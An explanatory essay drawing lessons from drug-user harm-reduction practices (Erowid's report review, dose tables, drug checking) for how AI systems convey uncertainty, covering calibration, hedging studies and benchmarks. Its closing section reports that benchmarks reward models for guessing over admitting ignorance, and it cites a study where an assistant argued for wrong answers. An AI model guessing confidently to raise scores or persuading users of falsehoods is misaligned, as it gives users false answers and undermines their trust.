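# What Drug-User Communities' Checking Practices Could Teach AI Systems About Communicating Uncertainty

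## Acting on advice that nobody can vouch for

People who use illegal drugs buy products that no regulator has inspected and follow advice that no professional body endorses. Since the 1990s, their communities have developed ways to cope with this. Volunteers review first-person accounts, compile dose ranges, urge people to try a small amount first, test samples chemically and post warnings about dangerous batches. People who ask an AI system questions are in a partly similar position. The answer is fluent, no one vouches for it, and the reader often cannot tell whether it is right. The drug communities' practices might therefore offer lessons in how AI systems can convey doubt and how their users can check what they read.

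Researchers have studied drug checking and trust in AI answers separately, but no published work appears to connect the two. Any claim that a drug-checking practice would also work for AI systems therefore rests on both bodies of evidence and on a judgement about how well they fit together.

### Harm reduction and the three unknowns

Harm reduction means reducing the damage drug use does without requiring people to stop. Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction?* lists services including needle and syringe programmes, supervised consumption rooms, drug checking and information on safer use, and the organisation counts 108 countries that support the approach in national policy. People can choose to give up drugs, but they don't have to do so to get help. The approach starts with a person who is going to use drugs anyway and looks for ways to make the next occasion less dangerous.

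People who buy illegal drugs lack three assurances that come with a pharmacy medicine: the label names the drug, the manufacturer controls the amount in each tablet, and a doctor or pharmacist has given some thought to the patient. HealthLink BC's *Illegal drugs*, a public information page from British Columbia, says the product may contain unexpected substances, its strength may be uncertain, and people respond differently to the same drug. Asking the seller may not help, because street sellers often do not know the contents either, according to DrugWise's *Purity*, a British guide to the subject.

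Much of the evidence on the first unknown, what the substance is, comes from drug-checking services, which analyse a sample for the person who intends to use it. *Understanding Drug and Alcohol Staff Perspectives on the Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of workers in drug and alcohol services, reports that at least 26 countries have such services. It also cites estimates that 12% to 27% of samples handed in at music festivals do not contain the expected drug. Outside festivals, *Risk reduction behaviours following the detection of unexpected drugs* (Tobias, Grant and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 447 people who had used drug-checking services in British Columbia. Of these, 38.9% reported that the analysis had found an unexpected active drug, most often a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) in something sold as an opioid. For 12.1%, the sample contained none of the drug they thought they had.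 People who bring in a sample may already suspect it, so these figures do not measure the market as a whole. More than four in five respondents had a regular source, but Tobias and colleagues cite earlier research in which a regular source did not necessarily mean a more consistent product.

A buyer who knows which drug they have may still not know how strong it is. Shover, Koncsol and colleagues (2025), in *High variation in purity of consumer-level illicit fentanyl samples in Los Angeles*, measured 353 samples that contained fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, or a close chemical relative. Purity ranged from 0.1% to 64.9% by mass. It can also vary widely within one neighbourhood on one day. The team gathered some samples in three sessions of two to four hours each, from about a quarter of a square mile of downtown Los Angeles. Among samples collected this closely together, the strongest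 white powder sold as fentanyl was 24 times as pure as the weakest. Suppose an invented drug, substance X, varied as much. A buyer could work out from one bag how much gives the effect they want, carefully weigh out the same amount from a second bag bought nearby, and take 24 times as much of the drug.

The third unknown is how this particular person will react. According to the review *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders*, people taking the same drug for the first time at an equivalent dose may find it rewarding, neutral or aversive, depending on their genes, their development and the setting. Tolerance, which builds up with repeated use, changes the response again. *Glowing Experience or Bad Trip?* (Mooseder, Malik and colleagues, 2022) used 36,711 first-person accounts to test whether information about the substance, the writer and the circumstances could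 predict if an experience had been positive, negative or associated with addiction. These facts correlated with the outcome but predicted it poorly. People who write such accounts are not representative of all drug users, but that alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Uncertainty about what a substance is also compounds uncertainty about how much to take. Advice about amounts assumes the substance is known, and Piercey, Schlechter and colleagues (2025) observe in *Use of reagent test kits and fentanyl test strips* that someone unsure what a sample contains may be unable to follow such advice at all.

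Because of stigma and criminalisation, people who use drugs cannot always get timely help in person. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how this pushes them online to work out safer practices together. Erowid, founded in 1995, is an online library of drug information whose volunteers review the first-person reports it publishes. Its staff do not claim that everything in it is accurate, and they describe the reports they receive as ranging from "extremely reliable" to "possibly fabricated". Bluelight, a discussion forum dating from 1997, has nearly half a million members. TripSit offers live chat at all hours and a drug wiki, and its helpers describe themselves on its *About* page as unpaid volunteers without professional training. PsychonautWiki is a volunteer-run encyclopedia of psychoactive substances and their effects, written by its community. All four deal mainly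 in advice. A person needs a chemical test, at home or from a drug-checking service, to find out what is in a particular bag.

### The reader of an AI answer

Someone reading an AI system's answer can judge it only by its wording, which reveals little about whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 122 people answers from three language models, each with the model's ordinary explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the readers' ratings ranked the right one higher only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal confidence, which the readers could not see, ranked the right one higher 75% to 78% of the time.

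In a further experiment, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. When people answering multiple-choice questions chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

The problem in these experiments was that non-experts could hardly tell from a confident paragraph whether it was correct, and newer models write such paragraphs at least as well. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are old, and their successors make fewer mistakes. Most of the readers also lacked expertise in the subjects, and experts would presumably have done better.

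Suppose someone putting up a shelf asks an AI system how much weight a wall anchor, the plug that grips the wall around a screw, will hold. They do not know what kind of wall they have. The system replies with a figure and a tidy explanation, but the figure may be correct for a different wall. Each of the drug user's unknowns has a rough counterpart here. The wall may be plasterboard, brick or old plaster. If it is plasterboard, the board may be thick or thin, sound or damp. The shelf, which is deep and loaded at the front edge, may also pull on the anchor in a way the figure does not allow for.

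The parallel is limited because drug users doubt the product as well as the advice. An accurate chart of dose ranges could still mislead someone whose powder is not the substance named at the top, which is why the communities put so much effort into examining the powder. Most people who ask an AI system a question have no doubtful product in hand, only an answer that may be wrong. Someone putting up a shelf on an unknown wall is closer to the drug user than a student who asks for the date of a treaty. A study finding that people change their plans after a chemical test is therefore evidence about checking products, and applying it to checking answers requires a further inference.

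### Calibration and discrimination

An adviser who is sometimes wrong can still be useful by showing how far to trust each answer. This depends on two properties that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if it tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

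A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by stated confidence. For each bin $B_m$ one takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, ignores whether the gap is positive or negative, and weights it by the bin's share of all the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

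Suppose a system gives 100 answers. It states 60 of them at 90% confidence, and 48 of those are right, which is 80%. It states the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 24 of those are right, which is exactly 60%. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{60}{100}\,|0.90 - 0.80| + \frac{40}{100}\,|0.60 - 0.60| = 0.06 + 0 = 0.06$$

The stated confidence is off by six percentage points on average, and all of the error comes from the answers stated with the most confidence. A reader could not tell from the 0.06 alone that the system was overconfident, because the formula ignores the direction of each gap.

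Steyvers and colleagues measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The readers' 59% to 60% was an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. In the worked example, 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones make 2,016 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 768 pairs, and the two tie in 960. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.62. So a system whose calibration error looks modest can be barely better than those readers at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

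Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe the extreme case of a system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users find the wrong answers. A shelf-builder who sees "60%" beside the anchor's figure learns how often the system is wrong in general, but nothing specific to this wall.

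A system that withholds its doubtful answers makes fewer errors, but it also withholds some correct answers. How many depends on how well its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, which can be measured by AUC. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated system that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUC of 0.71, near the lower end of the 0.70 to 0.85 range they found typical of published results on factual questions. To cut its error rate to 5% by not answering when unsure, the system had to discard 52% of its correct answers.

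A model's accuracy alone does not show how far its stated confidence can be trusted. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares fifteen models by Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but the benchmark ranks Claude Opus 4.6 as better calibrated. A single human tester, right only 70.5% of the time, finished in the top three. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a person would get by guessing blindly among four options and reporting 25% confidence each time. The leading laboratories have since released newer models, which may well score better.

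### Four questions to put to a check

If confidence does not reliably identify wrong answers, users have to check some answers themselves. Drug-user communities have tried many kinds of checks, and four questions help judge how good each one is and whether it would work elsewhere.

Checks differ in which errors they catch. A fentanyl test strip gives a yes-or-no result and, as Shover and colleagues point out, indicates whether fentanyl is present, not how much there is. It doesn't help someone who knows they have bought fentanyl and worries about its strength. The danger is false reassurance, or unjustified confidence from a check that could not have caught the error. The shelf-builder who knocks on the wall and hears a solid thud learns something about the wall but not whether the anchor is any good.

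Whether a check is worth doing also depends on the stakes. Checks take time and money, and some home drug tests use up part of the sample. A trial hole in the wall makes sense if the shelf will hang over a cot, but not if it will hold a postcard. Better tools can make checking faster. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a user study of people vetting AI-generated answers against a reference document, participants with a tool that retrieved relevant passages worked faster than those with the full text and reached comparable quality.

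People adjust their trust when they find out they were wrong, and seem to adjust it poorly otherwise, so the speed of feedback matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Some participants got an assistant instructed to argue for the wrong answer every time. It persuaded them 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they did not. Without that feedback, an assistant that was always right was no more persuasive, at 38%. Drug users often get feedback within minutes or hours, and it is sometimes disastrous. An overloaded wall anchor may hold for months, and by the time the shelf falls, its owner may have forgotten where the load figure came from.

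The last question is whether the check is independent of the advice. Three forum members who all read the same dosage page amount to one source. With AI systems, people may be tempted to use a second piece of AI text to confirm the first. Another group in *To Believe or Not To Believe* received a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They decided quickly, but their accuracy suffered from overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Software also selected the retrieved passages, but their words came from the document itself. If the shelf-builder asks the system whether it is sure, the reply is more AI text, like the explanation. Drilling a small hole and looking at the dust is closer to reading the passage, because the dust comes from the wall regardless of the system's assumptions about it.

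## First-person reports and how they are reviewed

Many of the substances people take have never been tested in a controlled study, and often the nearest thing to evidence is a trip report, a first-person written account of taking one. *A novel method for quantitative analysis of subjective experience reports* explains that Erowid collects these accounts, which it calls experience reports, partly for this reason. The writer usually names the substance, estimates the amount, and describes the setting and what happened over the next few hours. Hardly anyone can check the account afterwards. Erowid's volunteers still have to decide which accounts to publish, and they have described their process in some detail.

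### From submission to publication

In Erowid's early years, staff asked permission to republish accounts they had found on email lists and web boards. They added a submission form in 1998 and a review system in June 2000. The site's *Experience Report Reviewing* (2002) describes that system.

The form has fields for the substance, the amount and the method of taking it, along with the writer's narrative. A first reviewer reads the report, categorizes, edits and rates it, and then approves or rejects it. An approved report appears on the site immediately and joins a queue for a second, more senior reviewer, whose approval makes it a permanent part of the archive. A rejected report stays off the site but is permanently deleted only if the second reviewer agrees. Because one reviewer can publish a report but deleting one takes two, the process protects better against losing a useful account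 than against showing readers a bad one.

Ratings run from "Amazing" to "Marginal" and determine a report's position in the site's lists. In 2002, fewer than 1% of displayed reports had the top rating, about another 1% were "Very Good", and most were in the average range. Staff chose not to show the ratings clearly because such judgements upset some writers. Readers saw the order of the reports but not the grades behind it, so they mostly didn't learn about reviewers' doubts.

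The rating below "Marginal" was the "Cellar", for reports that were unfit to display but contained some information worth keeping. Erowid gives three examples: a mention of hospital treatment with no verifiable details or contact information, a very poor report of a reaction the staff had never heard of, and an implausible account of a rare combination. In 2002 only staff could consult these reports, but readers can now reach them through a button below the search results. Staff describe this change in the site news alongside Erowid's *Milestone* (2018). They were not certain it was a good idea, since they did not want to shame the writers or make people sort through seriously flawed reports. The reason to keep such reports is that one unsupported account of a strange reaction means little, but it might become useful if a second and third appear.

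Reviewers usually delete a report if they cannot tell what substance the writer took, but they keep a category for reports in which the drug turned out not to be what the writer expected. Mooseder and colleagues counted 438 of these, about 1% of the archive. Writers who discover such a mix-up can warn other buyers. A report filed under the wrong drug misleads people who look up that drug, and reviewers can catch the error only if the text contains a clue.

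By October 2002 people had submitted 17,396 reports to Erowid, and reviewers had processed 10,719 of them. They had published 4,527 (42%) and permanently declined 4,290. A first reviewer had turned down another 1,782, and 120 were on hold. The backlog was 6,797, with about 25 new reports arriving each day. Recruiting more reviewers was difficult because the work was duller than volunteers expected. Erowid asked newcomers to commit to at least 40 reports, and fewer than half of those who agreed got that far. One reviewer, who went by Scruff, had processed more than 2,800 reports and admitted being likely to delete any that were hard to understand. With so few people choosing the reports, their patience and taste affect what the archive contains.

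In 2004 Erowid added a triage stage, in which at least two trained volunteers grade each submission from A to F before a reviewer edits it. Erowid reported having 36 of these volunteers and five active reviewers by June 2006. Administrators could compare the grades and notice when one volunteer's differed from the rest. That helps make the grading consistent, although two graders can agree about a report that is false. The archive has kept growing. Mooseder and colleagues, who collected their data in 2021, put total submissions at over 100,000, of which Erowid had published about 35%. The BBC's *'I am melting, help me'* (2025) puts the collection at more than 45,000 reports.

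By reading an account, reviewers can judge whether it is legible, relevant and believable, but they cannot establish whether it is true. Erowid's staff wrote in 2002 that they could not tell how often people sent in invented reports, and few contributors can supply a laboratory result showing what they took.

### "Gives me" instead of "gives you"

Erowid's editors try to leave a writer's language alone, except that they deliberately change claims about everybody into claims about the writer. For example, they change "Mescaline gives you body tingles" to "Mescaline gives me body tingles", because the writer only has evidence about one person.

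Editors treat lecturing in the same way. Some writers draw broad rules from their own experiences, or even from experiences they don't describe. The editors try to keep the lesson but attribute it to the person who learned it. For example, "never take substance X in a crowd" might become "I took substance X in a crowd and wished I hadn't". Readers still get the warning, and they can see that it is based on one experience.

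The editors argued in 2006 that a first-person description of an experience "cannot be argued with" at a fundamental level. That is reasonable for "I felt calm" but much less so for "I took substance X", a claim about chemistry for which the writer may have only the seller's word. The first-person rule therefore protects readers from overgeneralised claims about effects, but not from mistakes about what the writer took or how much. A checklist that Jon Hanna compiled for the same issue of Erowid's newsletter addresses those mistakes by asking writers how certain they are that they identified the material properly, how they know, what tests they used and how precisely they weighed it.

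Erowid also leaves most spelling and grammar mistakes in place. Its staff explain that a report's diction, style and errors are often the only clues to who wrote it, and that readers can use them to decide how much weight to give the contents. After some visitors complained about the quality of the writing, the staff replied in 2006 that accepting only articulate reports would introduce a bias of its own. Reviewers do, however, reject reports that a flexible, college-level reader of English cannot follow.

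People on drug forums judge strangers by similar signs. For *Broscience*, Bilgrei (2018) interviewed members of two Norwegian forums about how they decide which user-written drug information, or "broscience", to trust. Shared stories made members feel they belonged to a trustworthy community, and the forums' slang also influenced whom they believed. These cues may well identify people with real experience of drugs, but experienced users can still be wrong about what they took, and dishonest users can learn the slang. Forum members can also reply to each other's posts, a safeguard that an archive of separate reports lacks.

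Erowid presents no evidence from testing that leaving the mistakes in reports helps readers spot unreliable ones. Spelling may reflect a writer's schooling more than how carefully they weighed the dose.

### What a large collection can and cannot tell

Aggregating reports is one way to try to avoid relying on a single person's account. Mooseder and colleagues, two of whom were on Erowid's staff, tried this with the published archive.

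The amounts people took were often hard to determine. Writers measured in grams and ounces but also in tablets, bowls, lines, drops and cookies, and the quantity of a drug could differ from one cookie to another. Many gave no amount. For the ten drugs the team studied most closely, the proportion of reports with a usable amount ranged from 87% for LSD to 14% for cocaine. Those figures depended on conversion rules that the team based on information about common doses from several websites, including Erowid, so using the converted amounts to confirm one of those sites' dose charts would partly be checking the chart against itself.

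The writers are also not typical of drug users. Men wrote 84% of the reports that state a gender, but they make up about 60% of people who report drug use in the European Union. A quarter of the reports involve at least one of seven hallucinogens, although hallucinogens account for only about 1% of past-month substance use in the United States. The archive covers 845 substances, but only 44% of them have more than ten reports, so a reader looking up any of the others has at most ten accounts to go on.

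The team tried unsuccessfully to predict outcomes using 7,414 reports with data on the substance or combination, the amount, the setting, and the writer's gender and weight. Erowid's reviewers had labelled 19% of these reports as difficult experiences, so a program that always predicted "not difficult" would be right 81% of the time. Of the models that matched this accuracy, the best identified only 0.4% of the difficult experiences. The equivalent model for "glowing" experiences identified 10% of them. Another model identified 88.5% of the glowing experiences, but with so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was 31%.

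Drug experiences may simply be unpredictable, but some of the failure to predict them could come from bad data, because the recorded amounts were rough and most of the substances were unconfirmed. Either way, a happy report by someone of similar weight, in a similar place, who believed they took a similar amount is not a good reason for a reader to expect a happy result.

The collection is more useful for suggesting what to investigate. Mooseder and colleagues found that reports about dextromethorphan, a drug available over the counter in the United States, were linked with health problems and, more weakly, with addiction. Doctors had published only scattered cases of dependence on it. The reports give researchers a reason to study dependence on the drug, though they cannot show how common it is. Interpreting such patterns takes knowledge from outside the archive, as *Anthropology with algorithms?*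 argues from an analysis of more than 20,000 Erowid reports.

### Checking the crowd against a laboratory

Few studies can compare what drug users tell each other with what the drugs contained. *Is online information on ecstasy tablet content safe?* (Vrolijk, Brunt and colleagues, 2017) did so using results from a Dutch monitoring system that analyses tablets for the people who hand them in. The study compared 471 statements about the contents of ecstasy tablets, posted on two websites in 2014 and 2015, with the system's laboratory results from within a 12-week window.

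The statements overstated the strength in 39.7% of cases and understated it in 17.6%. In 15.5%, the tablets contained substances that the statement did not mention. The team classed 15.3% of statements as dangerous, mainly because they greatly understated the strength or omitted an illegal or dangerous substance present in a relevant quantity.

These figures support both favourable and unfavourable views of crowd-sourced information. Barratt and Ritter (2017), in *Commentary on Vrolijk et al. (2017)*, point out that most of the statements were not dangerous and the errors leaned in the safer direction, since someone who believes a tablet is stronger than it is will tend to be more careful. Barratt was research director at Bluelight, a sister site of one of the two websites, and declares the connection. However, roughly one statement in seven was dangerous, and nothing in the figures suggests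 that a reader could tell which statements were dangerous.

Vrolijk and colleagues did find one visible clue to whether a statement was dangerous. Statements that gave a range of strengths instead of a single figure had about half the odds of being dangerous. Perhaps people who give a range have seen more results or take more care. Some of the link may also come from the scoring, because the team's conclusion lists omitting the relevant range as a dangerous fault. The finding therefore doesn't show that adding a range to a careless statement makes it safer.

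Barratt and Ritter were more troubled that most users could not see the accurate results. The Dutch system tells the person who submitted a tablet what was in it and warns the wider public only in an emergency. Everyone else has to rely on the websites. Barratt and Ritter attribute the restriction to a fear that reliable information would make the drug more attractive, and note that little evidence supports this fear.

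### The reports nobody writes

People who die after taking a drug do not write trip reports. Because of this survivorship bias, a collection of reports makes the drug look safer than it is.

Suppose $N$ people take substance X, a fraction $d$ of them die, and each survivor has a probability $r$ of writing a report. The expected number of reports is

$$N(1-d)\,r$$

If 1,000 people take a harmless version of X and 5% of survivors write about it, the archive gains 50 reports on average. If X kills one person in a hundred, the archive gains 49.5. No reader could detect the difference, and neither set of reports includes a death. Collecting ten times as many accounts would not help. A very large archive can avoid the unbalanced picture that a few unrepresentative reports can give, as Erowid's founders hoped, but it can't include accounts from people who are unable to write them.

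Reviewers had labelled about 7% of the archive's reports as involving health problems and about 3% as disasters, and some writers describe waking up in hospital. The archive lacks reports from people who died, are too ill to write, cannot remember what happened or fear prosecution.

Erowid's editorial rules may widen this gap. A friend who watched someone die could describe it, but the site rejects most second-hand accounts. In 2002, a report with an unverifiable mention of hospital treatment could end up in the Cellar, where readers would not see it. Both policies are reasonable because second-hand and unverifiable stories are easy to get wrong, but they can keep out reports of deaths and hospital treatment, which a cautious reader most needs to hear about.

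Medical case reports have nearly the opposite bias. Doctors usually write them about emergencies, so they rarely cover people who took the same drug and didn't need emergency care. Erowid's staff make this comparison too, and they concede that doctors' reports are stronger in some ways, because Erowid's contributors are mostly anonymous and seldom have toxicology results. Reading both kinds of report gives a better sense of the range of outcomes, but not of how often each occurs.

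### First-person hedges in AI answers

AI systems can also say who is in doubt. A hedge, or wording that signals doubt, can be personal ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but"). In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the difference matters. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these from real answers that Microsoft's Copilot gave in 2023, and four of the eight AI answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the AI answers, chosen at random, opened with a hedge.

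| Group | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI answers, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI answers, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges changed both results in the same direction, but those changes could be due to chance. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, the only significant difference was in how much people wanted to use the system again, so the results don't show that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear". People who saw no AI answers did slightly better than either hedged group, which is less surprising given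 that the system was wrong half the time.

Participants explained the hedges differently depending on the wording. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed them to limitations of the system itself, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, which more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A first-person hedge may therefore make people warier of the system in general, while an impersonal one makes them warier of a particular answer. This fits the first-person group's lower desire to use the system, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

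Because the hedges fell at random, they carried no information about which answers were wrong. Their benefit depended on the system being wrong so often. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge on a given answer went with a rise in participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the system was wrong, and a fall from 92.2% to 89.2% when it was right. If the system is right on a share $a$ of questions, random hedges of this kind break even when

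$$8.4\,(1-a) = 3.0\,a, \qquad a \approx 0.74$$

The same calculation gives about 0.57 for impersonal hedges. The estimates behind both figures are imprecise. Even so, as a system becomes more accurate, hedging its answers indiscriminately starts to do more harm than good, and hedges have to fall mainly on the answers that are wrong.

Later work has looked more at where doubt appears than at who voices it. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) made people agree with the AI system more. Marking it on the whole answer lowered their confidence in their own final answers. Marking it on relations within the answer led them to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the system's account of its uncertainty, so a more detailed display of doubt can evidently reduce checking.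 *U-Lens* (2026), which surveys this research, treats the speaker's perspective as one of several design choices, along with the strength of the hedge and the amount of text it covers.

### Attribution and the model's "I"

The part of Erowid's rule that seems most likely to carry over to AI systems is making clear whose evidence a claim rests on. An AI system asked about substance X could answer that it causes nausea, or that 11 of the 40 accounts it retrieved mention nausea and none of the writers had tested what they took. The second answer is less tidy, but it shows the reader that the claim rests on anecdotes, how many there are, and why they may be unreliable.

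According to research reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust in claims that the sources barely support. A named source is useful if it supports the claim and readers check it, but Kim's participants opened a source link on only about a third of the questions.

The first person in "gives me" carries weight in a trip report because the writer took the drug. A language model has not taken substance X, so "I'm not sure" in its answer is at best a signal that the answer may be wrong, and often a poor one. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models seldom hedged, and a 2023 study in which their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Newer models may do better. In Kim's experiment, though, people responded to the phrase even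 when researchers had inserted it at random, whether or not it reflected any doubt.

The same phrasing can also make people too trusting. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% with "I am certain it's". The published rates are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. Small differences therefore mean little, but these are large. Kim and colleagues warn against having systems express confidence in the first person because of this risk of overtrust.

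Fluent writing can also hide how much reports differ in reliability. Suppose someone asks an AI system to summarise 40 reports on substance X. One writer tested the sample and kept notes, and another can barely remember the evening. That difference may be obvious within a few lines of the original reports, but a summary can reduce both to "users report", which turns "gives me" back into something close to "gives you". The tone of a model's answer also doesn't have to come from its evidence. To build the dataset for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), researchers had a model write 50 versions of a reply to one question, ranging from high confidence to a refusal to answer.

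Losing the writer's style may matter less than it seems, because style was never strong evidence of accuracy. A summary could instead keep better evidence, such as whether each writer tested or weighed the substance, both of which are on Hanna's checklist. But many reports leave these details out, and a system would have to say they were missing, because filling them in would be inventing evidence.

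For the wall anchor, an AI system could attribute the load figure to the manufacturer, name the type of wall the manufacturer tested it in, and add that nobody has identified what type of wall the reader has. An answer such as "I've found these hold a shelf like yours" would claim experience the system does not have.

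## Dose ranges and labels for weak evidence

Someone who wants to know how much of a drug people usually take could read forty trip reports and tally the doses. It is quicker to read a dose table on a drug information site, which sorts amounts into five classes: threshold, light, common, strong and heavy. But unlike the reports, the table doesn't show who took what, or how they knew.

### Five classes defined by effect

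Each dose class is a range of amounts that people expect to produce a certain strength of effect. A threshold dose is the smallest that has a noticeable effect. A light dose has noticeable effects that are easy to ignore. A common dose produces the effects most users are looking for, a strong dose takes over the person's attention, and a heavy dose goes beyond what most users want. Sites word these definitions differently. Because the classes describe effects, a light dose of one drug may weigh many times as much as a heavy dose of another.

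The classes resemble an older scale from *PiHKAL*, a 1991 book by the chemist Alexander Shulgin and his wife Ann. Erowid's *PiHKAL Shulgin Rating Scale* reproduces it. The lowest level, plus/minus, marks a possible threshold effect. At plus one, the drug is certainly active, and the person can time its effects but cannot yet tell what kind they are. At plus two, the timing and nature of the effects are unmistakable, but an experienced user could still carry on with the day's plans. At plus three, the person cannot ignore the drug. A common dose corresponds roughly to plus two and a strong dose to plus three.

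The plus/minus level is valid only if a larger amount produces a greater response. Suppose someone takes 2 units of the invented substance X and feels a faint warmth. If 4 units on another day have a clearer effect, the warmth counts as a threshold effect. If 4 units do nothing, the warmth was a false positive, perhaps caused by nerves or a stuffy room. This test is better at exposing false positives than at confirming real effects, because a person who knows they have taken more may expect to feel more.

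Plus four on Shulgin's scale stands for a rare state of bliss that a drug may never produce again in the same person, not the next step up in intensity. Keeping it separate matters because a reader who mistook it for the top of the scale might try to reach it by taking more.

Shulgin's ratings describe past experiences. A dose table uses such descriptions to make predictions, so if people who took a certain amount reported a strong effect, the table lists that amount as a strong dose. The prediction holds for a new reader only if their body and their powder are similar to those of the people who reported the effect.

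### What goes into a table

Erowid's *Methoxphenidine Dose*, a page about a little-studied synthetic drug, shows how much qualification a dose table may need. It has separate tables for swallowing and snorting the drug, because the route changes how much reaches the blood and how fast. Both tables carry the label "very tentative". According to a caution on the page, the figures summarise data from users, research and other resources, describe what people report using, and are not recommendations.

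Some neighbouring bands overlap, so a single amount can be both light and common, or both common and strong. If one person finds an amount light and another finds it ordinary, a sharp boundary between the classes would be false precision. The heavy band has a lower limit but no upper one, so it doesn't show where the drug becomes likely to kill. A table built from survivors' reports would be a poor guide to that.

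The page also notes that some reports may describe a different substance sold as methoxphenidine. Such reports could shift a dose band up or down, and collecting more reports would not help if sellers kept making the same substitution. Readers who see "very tentative" know to trust the figures less, but they can't tell whether the reason is this problem, a shortage of reports or disagreement among them.

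Engel, Thal and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic trip sitting, dosages and intensities*, used a more formal method. They analysed 660 posts about trip sitting (looking after someone who has taken a psychedelic) from two online forums. A panel of experts then sorted the amounts into the five classes through a Delphi-style review, in which experts usually judge separately, see the others' judgements and revise their own.

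The panel's "common" doses were closer to those in clinical studies for well-researched substances, such as LSD and psilocybin, than for less-studied ones. This could mean that the forums and the panel get the amounts right when good evidence exists. It could also mean that forum members and experts had read the clinical studies, in which case the agreement would be partly a result of that reading and not independent confirmation. A panel can make classification more consistent, but it cannot determine the true weight of a dose that a forum member guessed.

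### Three meanings of one range

A range can be wide because people differ, because batches differ or because nobody knows the right figure. Suppose a table gives 10 to 30 units of powder as the common dose of substance X. If a person needs $n$ units of the pure drug and the powder has purity $p$, the amount of powder they need is

$$w = \frac{n}{p}$$

Suppose first that every batch is pure, so $p = 1$, and that people need anywhere from 10 to 30 units. One person always needs about 12 and another about 27. Once people learn their own figure, they can use it again as long as their tolerance and health do not change. They would learn nothing new from a laboratory test of the powder.

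The same range can arise when everyone needs exactly 6 units of the pure drug but purity varies from 20% to 60%. The weakest powder requires $6/0.2 = 30$ units and the strongest $6/0.6 = 10$. Someone who settled on 30 units from the weakest batch and then took 30 from the strongest would get 18 units of the drug, three times what they intended. Unless they know the purity of each new batch, they can't rely on their past experience to decide how much to take.

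Finally, suppose people and batches hardly vary, but the compilers have only three reports, of 10, 17 and 30 units. One writer measured with a spoon, one guessed, and one may have had a different drug. The right amount could be 5 units, so a reader who chose the bottom of the range to be careful would take twice that. Neither personal experience with another drug nor a purity figure would make the range more reliable. The reader should treat it as a record of three claims and look for better evidence before relying on it.

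More reports help in only one of these cases, when the reporting errors are random and independent. The uncertainty about an average then shrinks with the square root of the number of reports, so going from 4 reports to 100 cuts it to a fifth. More reports don't remove differences between people or between batches. If a site prints the lowest and highest amounts anyone has mentioned, its range will tend to widen as the collection grows.

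Real dose tables mix all three. Erowid's methoxphenidine page has a caution about differences between people and a note about misrepresented substances, which covers one kind of ignorance, but it has no warning about varying purity. Purity could be the largest source of variation in a market as uneven as the one for fentanyl in Los Angeles.

### Tests that reward guessing

AI systems also give a single answer without separating the kinds of doubt behind it, and they often express no doubt at all. This may be partly because of how developers test them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but can't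 lower it.

Suppose two models are tested on 100 questions, and both can answer 60 without guessing. On the other 40, one model says "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 10 right. A developer who picks models by accuracy will choose the one that guesses, because it scores 70% rather than 60%, even though it also gives users 30 false answers.

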